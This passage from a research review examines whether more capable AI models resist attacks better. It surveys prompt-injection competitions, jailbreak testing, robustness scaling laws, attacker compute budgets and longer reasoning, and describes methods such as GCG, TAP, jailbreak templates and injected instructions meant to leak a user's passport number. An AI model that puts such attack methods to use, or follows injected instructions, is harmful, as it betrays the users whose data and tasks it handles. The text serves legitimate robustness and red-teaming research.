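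Across the 13 models that Dziemian and colleagues tested, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, so more capable models tended to resist attacks better. *Safetywashing* found the opposite for human jailbreaks. Its correlation was also negative, at −31.4%, but Ren and colleagues measured resistance instead of attack success, so more capable models tended to do worse.

The correlation of −0.31 among 13 models was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). By the standard approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability could have a strong protective effect, no effect, or a mild harmful one. The competition doesn't show that capability is irrelevant, because other differences between models were large enough to hide whatever effect it has.

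Comparing models from the same developer removes some of those differences, and in these comparisons the more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on the smallest, Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. This is the competition's best evidence that capability improves robustness, but it covers only a few models. Conditions also differed, since Haiku used step-by-step reasoning and Sonnet and Opus did not. A developer may also give its largest model more safety training.

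Differences between developers were bigger. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe affect its robustness to attack more than its capability does.

They also replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. KataGo seems to have developed new weaknesses as it lost old ones during training, whereas these language models mostly share the same weaknesses, and the robust ones have fewer. This suggests that robustness against prompt injection is a fairly general property that training can improve, which is encouraging for defenders.

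### Better models or better defences?

Skilled attackers now take much longer to get past AI models' safeguards. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, once found universal jailbreaks in minutes but later needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. The figures come from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

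Models also became more capable over the same period, so the increase alone can't show what caused it. *State of Jailbreaks* (Xander Davies, 2025) provides a more direct test from the institute's work. Capability scores predicted resistance to jailbreaks with an R² of 0.097, so they accounted for about a tenth of the variation between models. Safeguards against biological misuse lasted five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Like the gap between subjects that Gleave discussed, this suggests targeted work on biology more than general capability. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers can add filters and monitors around a closed model, but someone who downloads a model can leave them out. Davies attributes the progress to investment in engineering rather than greater intelligence.

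Shi and colleagues at Google attacked Gemini 2.0, which had no special training against prompt injection, and its successor, Gemini 2.5, which had been through adversarial training. They tried to make each model pass on a user's passport number by email or through a calendar event, and they optimized the attacks separately for each model. Across six combinations of attack method and task, the success rate was an average of 47 percentage points lower against Gemini 2.5.

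Results varied widely around this average. One method produces odd-looking strings of text, and its success rate on the calendar task fell from 98.6% to zero. TAP writes its attacks in ordinary language, and its success rate on the same task fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Gemini 2.5 was much more capable than its predecessor, and Shi and colleagues think this probably reduced the gain in robustness to attacks in ordinary language. If they are right, adversarial training had to make up for a disadvantage that came with the added capability. They did not test Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training, so this remains a guess.

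They did, however, test a defence without changing the model. On the calendar task, they added a warning to Gemini 2.0's prompt telling it not to reveal private information, then let TAP adapt to the warning. TAP's success rate fell from 100% to 10.8%. With the same warning, its success rate against Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. A short instruction therefore reduced this attack's success far more than a new generation of model with adversarial training did, although the instruction could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

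The Gemini tests also show how easily a developer could overestimate its progress by reusing old attacks. When Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimized for Gemini 2.0, the success rate dropped from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. This result alone made Gemini 2.5 look far more secure than it was. Testing KataGo's defences against only the original adversary was misleading in the same way.

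More recent figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report published with that model. On 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal tests of hidden instructions, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. OpenAI credits adversarial training against its automated attacker, which it has expanded from one model to the next.

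That explanation is plausible, but Astra is also more capable than Sol, and comparing the two can't separate the effects. Gray Swan's attacks are also a fixed set, so the warning from Gemini applies. Participating developers receive the attacks that worked on their own models, so a later model may have been trained on attacks similar to those in the test. OpenAI's tests of multi-turn jailbreaks are stronger evidence of a real improvement. Astra did better than earlier models there too, against attackers that adapted to its replies and were quite different from those used in training.

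Anthropic's newer models have not improved on every test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. If capability were the main influence on these results, we would expect them to be more uniform.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results from Gray Swan's automated attacker, but cautions that the attacker learned its methods against Claude models. Its attacks may work less well on other models, which would make those models look more robust than they are.

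The setting can also matter more than the model. According to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 95% after about 15 attempts, so some scenarios must be much more resistant than others.

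An attack success rate means little without the setting and the number of attempts. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a published figure of 8.5% for prompt injection. Astra's is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries, using attacks that had already worked on some model. Gemini's is the success rate of a single try, averaged over all the contestants' attempts, including failed ones.

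## How much robustness do larger models and longer reasoning buy?

Comparisons of released models are mostly inconclusive, so some researchers vary one factor, such as a model's size or how long it reasons, and keep the rest fixed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* proposed doing this with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or training computation. These laws often look like straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the slope shows how fast performance improves.

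Gleave and McLean wanted to compare how fast robustness and capability improve as models grow. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them widens. If both improve at the same rate, the gap stays about the same and neither attackers nor defenders gain an advantage. If robustness improves faster, scaling should eventually close much of the gap. In March 2023 they knew of no quantitative scaling law for robustness, and FAR.AI began looking for one.

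### Larger language models

FAR.AI published its first results in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, which used Pythia, a family of open language models with similar architectures and the same training data. The researchers replaced each model's last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that chooses between two labels. They then trained the models on four tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive (IMDB), whether an email is spam (Spam), whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch) and which of two words is longer (WordLength).

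The attacker could add ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of the text. This didn't change the correct answer, since a spam email with ten odd tokens at the end is still spam. One attack tried random tokens until some worked. The other was GCG, the optimization method from the jailbreak tests in *Safetywashing*, which uses the model's internals to choose better tokens.

Without a defence, larger models tended to resist attacks better, but the effect was weak and noisy. On Spam, robustness hardly changed between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. To see how much of this was luck, the researchers repeated the experiment with slightly earlier versions of the same models, saved during the last 3% of pretraining. Changing the version or random seed could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. The researchers suggest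 that training can find many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, that only some of these happen to withstand attack, and that size has little influence on which one it finds.

The advantage of larger models was much clearer with adversarial training. The researchers started with 2,000 ordinary examples, added 200 attacked ones in each round, and retrained models of up to about a billion parameters. Larger models became robust in fewer rounds and levelled off at a lower attack success rate. They also did better when the researchers tripled the number of GCG steps. On IMDB, after ten rounds of training, this stronger attack succeeded about half the time against the smaller models but less than 20% of the time against the larger ones. When the researchers trained models against random tokens and tested them against GCG, only the larger models benefited. They may have learned something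 like a general rule to ignore suspicious text at the end of an input.

The researchers note that each round of adversarial training takes more compute for a larger model. With the same amount of compute, a small model could train for many more rounds and might catch up. The advantage of size is clearest when adversarial examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them by hand.

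*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the full version of this work, and adds Pythia models with 12 billion parameters, the newer Qwen2.5 family, and more tasks and attacks. The caveat about compute proved important, because larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to become equally robust, but used more computation.

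The new experiments did not reproduce the finding about random tokens. Training against random tokens helped small models more, cutting GCG's success rate against them from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models gained little. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple training is enough to improve a model that fails almost every time, but not one that is already moderately robust. Larger models did perform better when the attack's position changed. After training on attacks at the end of the text, they kept most of their robustness against attacks inserted 90% of the way through, but no model was reliably robust against attacks at the beginning.

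The undefended Pythia models also show that the answer to FAR.AI's question about slopes depends on the task, even when the models and attack method are the same. On IMDB, accuracy on ordinary reviews rose from 86% for the smallest model to about 95% for the largest. GCG fooled the smallest model on nearly every review it had classified correctly, and the largest on less than 20%, so the robustness gap shrank from about 86 percentage points to less than 20. On WordLength, ordinary accuracy rose from 88% to 96% but the larger models were no more robust, so the gap grew slightly. On Spam, Howe and colleagues found that a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about 50 times smaller.

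Howe and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5's chat models with harmful requests, and robustness rose steadily with model size. The researchers think the results differ from those for the classifiers because the chat models had already been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each example.

### When attackers spend more too

Developers are not the only ones with access to more computation. Howe and colleagues therefore measured how much an attacker needs in order to fool an adversarially trained model 2% of the time, and compared it with the computation spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the results lie close to straight lines, which corresponds to

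attack cost = k × (training cost)^s

where k is a constant and s is the slope. If s is 1, a developer who doubles the training also doubles the attacker's cost. On Spam, s was below 1 for every size of Pythia. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%, so attacks would succeed more often if both sides doubled their spending. The slope was even less favourable when the attack differed from those used in training.

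Size did help the defender in one respect, as the lines for larger models were in a better position for the defender. Howe and colleagues say that if this continues, attacking very large models could eventually take more compute than defending them. This extrapolates from models of at most 12 billion parameters. Gleave was less hopeful in his 2024 talk on these experiments, saying that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit, so the balance stays about the same.

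Gleave also said that defence required orders of magnitude more computation than attack. Defenders are at less of a disadvantage than this ratio implies, because the attack figure is for a single input, whereas a developer trains a model once for all its users. Leading developers also have far more computation than most attackers.

A worked example shows how a larger model can look safer without making anyone safer. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with harmful requests and counted the computation needed to succeed on half of them. With GCG, it took an average of 20 trillion arithmetic operations per request for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 400 trillion for the one with 7 billion. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success rise roughly as a power of the computation spent, which we can write as

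p / (1 − p) = (C / C₅₀)^a

Here p is the attack success rate, C is the attacker's computation and C₅₀ is the computation that gives a 50% success rate. We assume for simplicity that a is 1.

An attacker who can spend 20 trillion operations per request succeeds 50% of the time against the small model. The odds of success against the large model are 20/400, or a success rate of about 5%. A company that switches to the large model and repeats its old test will report a tenfold improvement. Suppose attackers' budgets then grow to 400 trillion operations, because chips get cheaper or because the better model is worth more to break. Attackers now succeed 50% of the time against the large model, the same rate as against the small model before the switch. They would succeed 95% of the time against the small model with this budget, so the switch offset the growth in budgets but did not reduce the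 success rate below its original level.

Much of the twentyfold rise in the compute needed for an attack comes from the size of the target model. GCG has to run the target many times, and a model with about 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times as much compute per run. The larger model also resisted the attack better, with GCG's success rate within ten steps falling from 99% to 73%.

An attacker may need little extra computation to break the larger model. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tried ready-made jailbreak templates, which take little computation. Succeeding on half the requests with these took 8 trillion operations against the small model and 23 trillion against the large one. An attacker who spent 20 trillion operations per request using GCG on the small model could therefore switch to templates and do as well against the large one with about 14% more computation. Within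 ten attempts, templates succeeded on 99% of requests with the small model and 94% with the large one.

Attackers can also use better models to write their attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and the success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This suggests that a new model is best protected against such attacks while nobody outside the company that developed it has one as capable. That protection should weaken as equally capable models become available.

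### Scaling up robust image classifiers

For image classifiers, researchers have a much more exact scaling law. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran hundreds of training runs on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that Mądry and colleagues used. Every network went through adversarial training, mostly on computer-generated pictures. One of their formulas for the loss is

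L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. A, B, E and the two exponents are constants that they fitted to the results, although B and E also depend on the quality of the generated pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they get.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formulas to choose better combinations of network size and data. Their best network classified 93.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 73.7% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. The second figure was about three points above the previous record. But the formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available at the time. That is hundreds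 of millions of times the computation used for their best network.

The 90% ceiling was partly a fault in the test. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the network. Assuming they would have got all the other pictures right, their average accuracy was 90.5%. Three people from the same team are a small sample, but their score is strikingly close to the predicted ceiling. In some cases the attack had changed the picture so much that it clearly showed a different animal, and the network's answer was sensible. The researchers judged 727 pictures invalid, and without them the network's accuracy under attack rises to 79.5%.

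In terms of FAR.AI's three slopes, robustness is rising faster than capability on CIFAR-10, because the best ordinary accuracy is already close to 100%. This is the hopeful case, but closing the gap through scale alone would take an infeasible amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs more efficient training methods and better architectures. They also adversarially trained their networks at every size, so the gains came from scaling up a defence and don't show how much robustness general capability would provide without one.

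### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use more computation after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer can let it write more of them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether this makes models harder to attack. The study used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with no adversarial training for the study's tasks.

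In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked section of the prompt, where an attacker tried to make them give a wrong answer. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted in web pages. When the models reasoned very little, slightly more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, probably because the models needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions.

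Forty people also tried to jailbreak o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took about 16 attempts, so the improvement was not smooth. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

Longer reasoning did not help when the rules were vague. Zaremba and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests, often by removing any sign of bad intent, and this attack succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. They attribute this mostly to how the answers were graded, because a general answer to a harmless-sounding question may not break any rule. Safety policies usually contain some ambiguity, though, so the exception matters in practice. Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. One prompt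 got o1-mini to reason less, which made it easier to fool. Attacks also tended to succeed more often when the reasoning was unusually long, because the model had sometimes become stuck in an unproductive loop.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller open models. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 tokens to 16,000, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, which also agrees with OpenAI's results.

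Their disagreement concerns an assumption in the OpenAI study, that attackers see only the final answer. Suppose each token of reasoning has at least a probability q of revealing something it shouldn't, such as a password. The chance of a leak somewhere in L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − q)^L

If q is 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found the same trend when they scored the reasoning instead of the answer. For one model, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. How much this matters depends on the attack. A model that considers an injected instruction and then rejects it has done no harm, but a password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked even if the final answer leaves it out. Hiding the reasoning is not a complete solution, because some models use tools while they reason and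 could carry out a harmful action before they answer.

Longer reasoning also gives limited protection against attacks through images. OpenAI tested a vision-capable version of o1 on images altered to fool a different model, and more reasoning reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025). The paper suggests that a model has to make some sense of an attacked input before reasoning about it can help, and that it learns to do so through training on similar inputs.

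McDonald and colleagues compared three models of similar design that had received different amounts of adversarial training. Each model described a picture while an attacker altered the pixels to make it produce an insult. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture, and measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the insult is less likely. The instruction raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust model, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for the moderately robust one. The attack on the least robust model succeeded despite the instruction. In a separate test, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained its image-processing component. At least for images, extra reasoning therefore seems to strengthen a defence that already works, but not to replace one.

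### What each route costs

In these experiments, adversarial training made spam classifiers more robust with far less computation than pretraining a larger model. Gleave said in his talk that making a spam classifier a thousand times larger reduced the attack success rate from around 90% to 10%, which he called inefficient. Howe and colleagues spent only 0.001% as much computation on adversarial training as on pretraining, and an attack that had fooled their spam classifiers half the time then succeeded less than 10% of the time. Robustness from a larger model requires no extra computation only if the developer was going to build that model anyway.

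Training choices also made more difference than size in the experiments with jailbreak templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after successive training stages. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned from example answers, 67% after training on people's preferences, and 90% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. By comparison, a fifteenfold increase in the size of Qwen2.5 changed the success rate by only five percentage points. Training that makes a model more useful can evidently undo some of its robustness.

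Longer reasoning is the best evidence that making a model more capable can be an easy way to make it more robust. It improves performance on ordinary tasks and also helps models ignore injected instructions, without any work on specific attacks. Zaremba and colleagues anticipated the charge of safetywashing and acknowledged that extra reasoning makes models more capable. They replied that Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations between capability and scores on similar robustness tests. Those correlations are a good reason to think that the tests don't simply measure capability. They don't address the worry that making models more robust also makes them more capable, because extra reasoning improved both robustness and ordinary performance in the same model.

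Their stronger argument is that a developer can turn up the reasoning of an existing model just for high-stakes decisions, without building a new model. But when that is no longer enough, a company that relies on reasoning to stop prompt injections has a security motive to build models that reason better. Better reasoning also makes models more capable at mathematics, coding and planning.

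## Do the methods that make models robust also make them more capable?

Longer reasoning is unusual among defences because it also makes a model better at ordinary tasks. Attempts to make models robust have more often made them slightly worse. Where this happens, robustness research does little to speed up capabilities directly, and the main remaining worry is that developers will build stronger models to make up for the loss. In some experiments, however, training on attacked inputs has made models more accurate, and several of these results come from researchers who borrowed the technique to improve accuracy.

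### Why robustness can cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes a simple task on which no model can be both very accurate and robust. A spam filter can illustrate this abstract task. The filter has one strong clue, which equals 1 or −1 and is right for 95% of emails. It also has 900 weak clues. Each is a number that averages 0.1 for spam and −0.1 for legitimate email, but its standard deviation is 1, so its sign is right only 54% of the time.

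A filter that uses only the average of the 900 weak clues is right 99.9% of the time. That average has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033, and for spam it is centered on 0.1, three standard deviations above zero.

If an attacker can change every clue by up to 0.2, the strong clue still works, because a 1 moved to 0.8 is still recognizable as a 1. But the attacker can make the weak clues of a spam email average −0.1, as they normally do for a legitimate one, and the filter that relied on them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A filter that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

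A cleverer combination of clues can't escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most

p/(1 − p) × δ

where p is the reliability of the strong clue, here 0.95. A filter with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

This is because the filter with 99% accuracy can be wrong on only 1% of emails, while the strong clue is misleading in 5%. When the strong clue is misleading and the weak clues disagree with it, the filter must therefore follow the weak clues at least four times out of five. The attack makes a typical email look just like one of these, but now the strong clue is right and the weak clues are wrong. The filter still follows the weak clues at least four times out of five, so it can be right on at most a fifth of the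 95% of emails whose strong clue is correct, which is 19% of all emails.

More training data would not help, because the weak clues are informative and an accurate filter should use them when nobody is interfering. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that, for a common type of linear classifier, ordinary training produces the fragile filter and adversarial training produces the one with 95% accuracy.

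The proof assumes that no clue is both very reliable and hard to change, which may not hold in practice. People recognize cats accurately and are not fooled by faint noise, so reliable, hard-to-change clues presumably exist for cats. Tsipras and colleagues reply that a network may still rely on brittle clues when better ones exist. They add that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore those brittle clues.

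*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives a similar account in terms of shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer only while conditions stay the same. A model can become more accurate by using shortcuts, but it has to give them up to become robust. The paper also cites a theoretical result that agents which stay robust across many environments must have learned a causal model of the world. That would make sufficiently broad robustness inseparable from capability. However, the result concerns agents whose surroundings change, and resisting faint noise in a photograph may require much less.

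### How large the tax has been

The performance that image models lose when they are made robust has been easy to measure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it, which tends to remove the attacker's changes too. On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, DiffPure lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 99.43% to 94%, making errors about ten times as common. In 2022, another defence, DensePure, had the highest mathematically guaranteed accuracy under attack. It scored 84% on ordinary pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Undefended models had reached that level four years earlier, and the best had since reached 91%.

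Undefended models show a related pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the more accurate ones. For one attack, the fitted curve implies that a model with 80% accuracy can be fooled by changes about a third as large as those needed for a model with 60%. One suggested reason is that a model must be sensitive to fine detail to tell similar dog breeds apart, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. This correlation is across different designs, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same network with and without a defence.

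Part of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes from requiring a model to withstand every permitted change to an input. Robey and colleagues required it to withstand only most of them. They proved that in some simple settings with many dimensions, a model can meet this relaxed target with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even if the share of changes it may get wrong is tiny. This is useful for preventing accidents but less useful for defending against attackers, because an attacker will look for the changes that the relaxed target ignores.

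In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside assessed how much progress in each main area of safety research would add to general capabilities. For images, they thought that nearly all robustness methods failed to raise ordinary accuracy and that adversarial training dramatically lowered it, so researchers could easily avoid improving general capabilities as a side effect. For text, they thought that training on automated attacks added little to general capabilities, but that training on adversarial examples people wrote by hand in natural language did seem to make models more capable.

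They gave no figures for these judgements. They thought robustness was negatively correlated with general capability, and they listed this as a criticism of the field as well as a reassurance. A method that makes every model worse does not advance capabilities, but developers may also decline to use it.

### Attacked inputs as extra training data

There is an old argument that adversarial training should improve ordinary accuracy. Developers routinely enlarge a training set with altered copies of its pictures, such as flipped or cropped ones, because a good model should give the same answer for each copy. An attacked picture is also an altered copy, and the one the model is most likely to get wrong. Tsipras and colleagues saw this benefit when they trained on few examples, especially for handwritten digits. It shrank as they added data, and eventually the adversarially trained models were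 less accurate than normally trained ones.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that networks trained on both ordinary and attacked pictures lose accuracy because the two kinds differ. Many image networks contain layers that rescale the numbers passing through them, using the average and spread of the current batch of pictures. Attacked pictures have different averages from ordinary ones, so a mixed batch gets a scale that suits neither. Their method, AdvProp, gives attacked pictures their own rescaling layers during training, while both kinds share the rest of the network. After training, it discards these extra layers.

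AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of a leading network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5% to 85.2%. With AdvProp, the next smaller network in the family scored 0.3 points higher than the normally trained B7, using about half the computation per picture. B7 also improved from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult but unaltered photographs that *Safetywashing* found to be almost a pure measure of capability. Larger networks gained more.

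AdvProp is a clear case of a capabilities externality, because a technique from robustness research helped other people build better models. It is not a case of a robust model turning out to be more capable, since Xie and colleagues aimed for accuracy and judged AdvProp by it, and the finished network drops the layers it used for attacked pictures.

Their other experiments help explain why earlier researchers had seen only losses in accuracy. Training EfficientNet-B3 on attacked pictures alone cut its accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. Mixing attacked and ordinary pictures without the separate layers lowered the accuracy of ResNets, an older family of networks, by 1.4 to 3.2 points, but raised that of EfficientNet-B7 by 0.6. Earlier studies had used weaker networks and let the attacker change each pixel by up to four times as much. Whether robustness training lowers accuracy, and by how much,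 therefore depends on the network and on how strong an attack it has to withstand.

### Worse on one test, better on others

A robust classifier can be less accurate on the data it was trained on and still have learned something more useful for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) using transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network trained on one large dataset to a smaller task. They trained networks on ImageNet with and without adversarial training, then adapted both kinds to twelve other image datasets.

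Salman and colleagues first kept each network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. The robust networks did at least as well as the ordinary ones on all twelve datasets. On CIFAR-10 they reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary networks, but on several other datasets the difference was less than a percentage point. When the researchers retrained the whole network for each task, the robust networks still did better on most datasets, though by less, and tied on the rest. The robust networks were also better starting points for systems that locate and outline objects in a scene.

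For one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised accuracy after retraining on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. Measuring capability by ImageNet accuracy alone would have shown a large loss and missed the improvement.

Salman and colleagues think that accuracy and robustness work against each other here. Among equally robust networks, those with better ImageNet accuracy transferred better, as usual. Robustness seems to help transfer separately, perhaps because it forces a network to ignore details that people also ignore and to rely on features that remain useful on other tasks. The best amount of robustness varied by dataset. Fairly strong adversarial training worked best for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures are tiny and coarse. For most of the other datasets, it was best to train against changes about ten times smaller, which gives correspondingly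 less protection.

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) studied the case where developers want the adapted model to be robust too. Starting from a robust ImageNet network gave better accuracy on ordinary pictures than adversarial training from scratch, and was three times faster than fine-tuning on attacked pictures from the new task. The advantage was most consistent when each class had few examples, which agrees with what Tsipras and colleagues found about scarce data.

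### Adversarial training for language

Several groups found that robustness methods improved the ordinary performance of language models, which earlier work on images had not led them to expect. A sentence has no pixels to adjust, so the groups altered its embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. A real attacker could not type these altered embeddings, because most of them don't correspond to any word. But the alterations are easy to compute and rarely change what the sentence should mean.

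In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) explicitly set aside the security benefits of adversarial training to study its effect on ordinary performance. Their method attacks each sentence in several small steps and saves the information from each step for training the model, so little computation is wasted. They applied it while adapting two language models to GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. The average score of BERT-base rose from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8.

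Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the technique into pretraining. Their method, ALUM, minimizes

E[ L(h(x), y) + α · max over δ of L(h(x + δ), h(x)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the model's answer on the altered input with its answer on the original, so it penalizes the model for changing its answer, whether or not the original answer was right. The constant α sets the weight of this penalty. Liu and colleagues found that this objective works better than the usual one for pretraining, in which a model predicts missing words. Several words may fit a gap equally well, so it makes little sense to insist on one of them.

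An adversarial training step took about one and a half times as long as an ordinary one, so Liu and colleagues also trained the standard BERT model for more steps to match the time. On a reading-comprehension test, the standard model scored 88.5, the longer-trained one 89.6 and the ALUM model 90.8. Nearly half of ALUM's apparent benefit therefore came from longer training. The RoBERTa results are stronger evidence for ALUM. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, more ordinary pretraining raised RoBERTa-large's score only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while ALUM raised it to 90.9%.

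Liu and colleagues report that ALUM also improved robustness. For example, RoBERTa-large's score on ANLI rose from 49.7% to 57.0%. But ANLI and the other robustness tests were fixed sets of questions, and nobody attacked the finished models directly. *Safetywashing* also found that ANLI scores closely followed general capability. The gains in robustness and capability may therefore mostly reflect the same improvement in language understanding.

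These results seem to conflict with Hendrycks and Woodside's view that automated attacks on text add little to capabilities, though that depends on what counts as little. FreeLB raised BERT-base's GLUE score by 1.1 points, while RoBERTa-large, a bigger model trained on far more data, scored about 10 points higher than BERT-base. FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's score by only 0.3 points. Both models are very small by current standards, and if the benefit keeps shrinking as models improve, it may be negligible for the largest ones. The experiments didn't include models large enough to tell.

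### Which errors does the training remove?

Some people in AI safety hold almost the opposite view, that adversarial training mainly boosts capabilities. A research team notices that its model makes some obvious and predictable mistakes and trains it to stop making them, which gives customers a better model. On this view the method may even be bad for safety, since the team removes only the faults it can see. Adversarial training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against another, and it may create new weaknesses.

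The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different kinds of mistakes in mind. Hendrycks and Woodside were mostly thinking of faint changes to pixels. Ordinary photographs don't contain noise calculated to make a model label a cat as guacamole, so learning to resist such noise doesn't improve a model's performance on them, and may require it to give up some useful clues. The critics are thinking of mistakes that a developer would notice and want to fix anyway. For example, if testers discover that a customer-service model misreads double negatives and write hundreds of sentences to exploit this, training on those sentences will also help the model understand honest customers who write that way.

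Human-written adversarial text, the exception that Hendrycks and Woodside allowed, is similar to the double negatives, as are the inputs in an experiment by Kindermans and Staats. Their attacker was limited to natural pictures, and the errors that remained were much like ordinary test errors. Training on such inputs amounts to training on hard examples. As a rule of thumb, adversarial training improves ordinary performance to the extent that the attacked inputs resemble those the model receives in normal use. ALUM and FreeLB fit this rule only loosely, because altered embeddings don't occur in normal use. Liu and colleagues speculate that changes to embeddings stay closer to natural language than changes to pixels do to natural pictures.

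It is harder to tell whether learning to resist prompt injection makes a model more capable. An agent that learns to carry on with its task when a web page contains hostile instructions might also get better at ignoring irrelevant text on ordinary pages, or it might start ignoring instructions it should follow. We can't tell from the comparisons of successive OpenAI and Google models, because the models also differ in many other ways.

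### Circuit breakers

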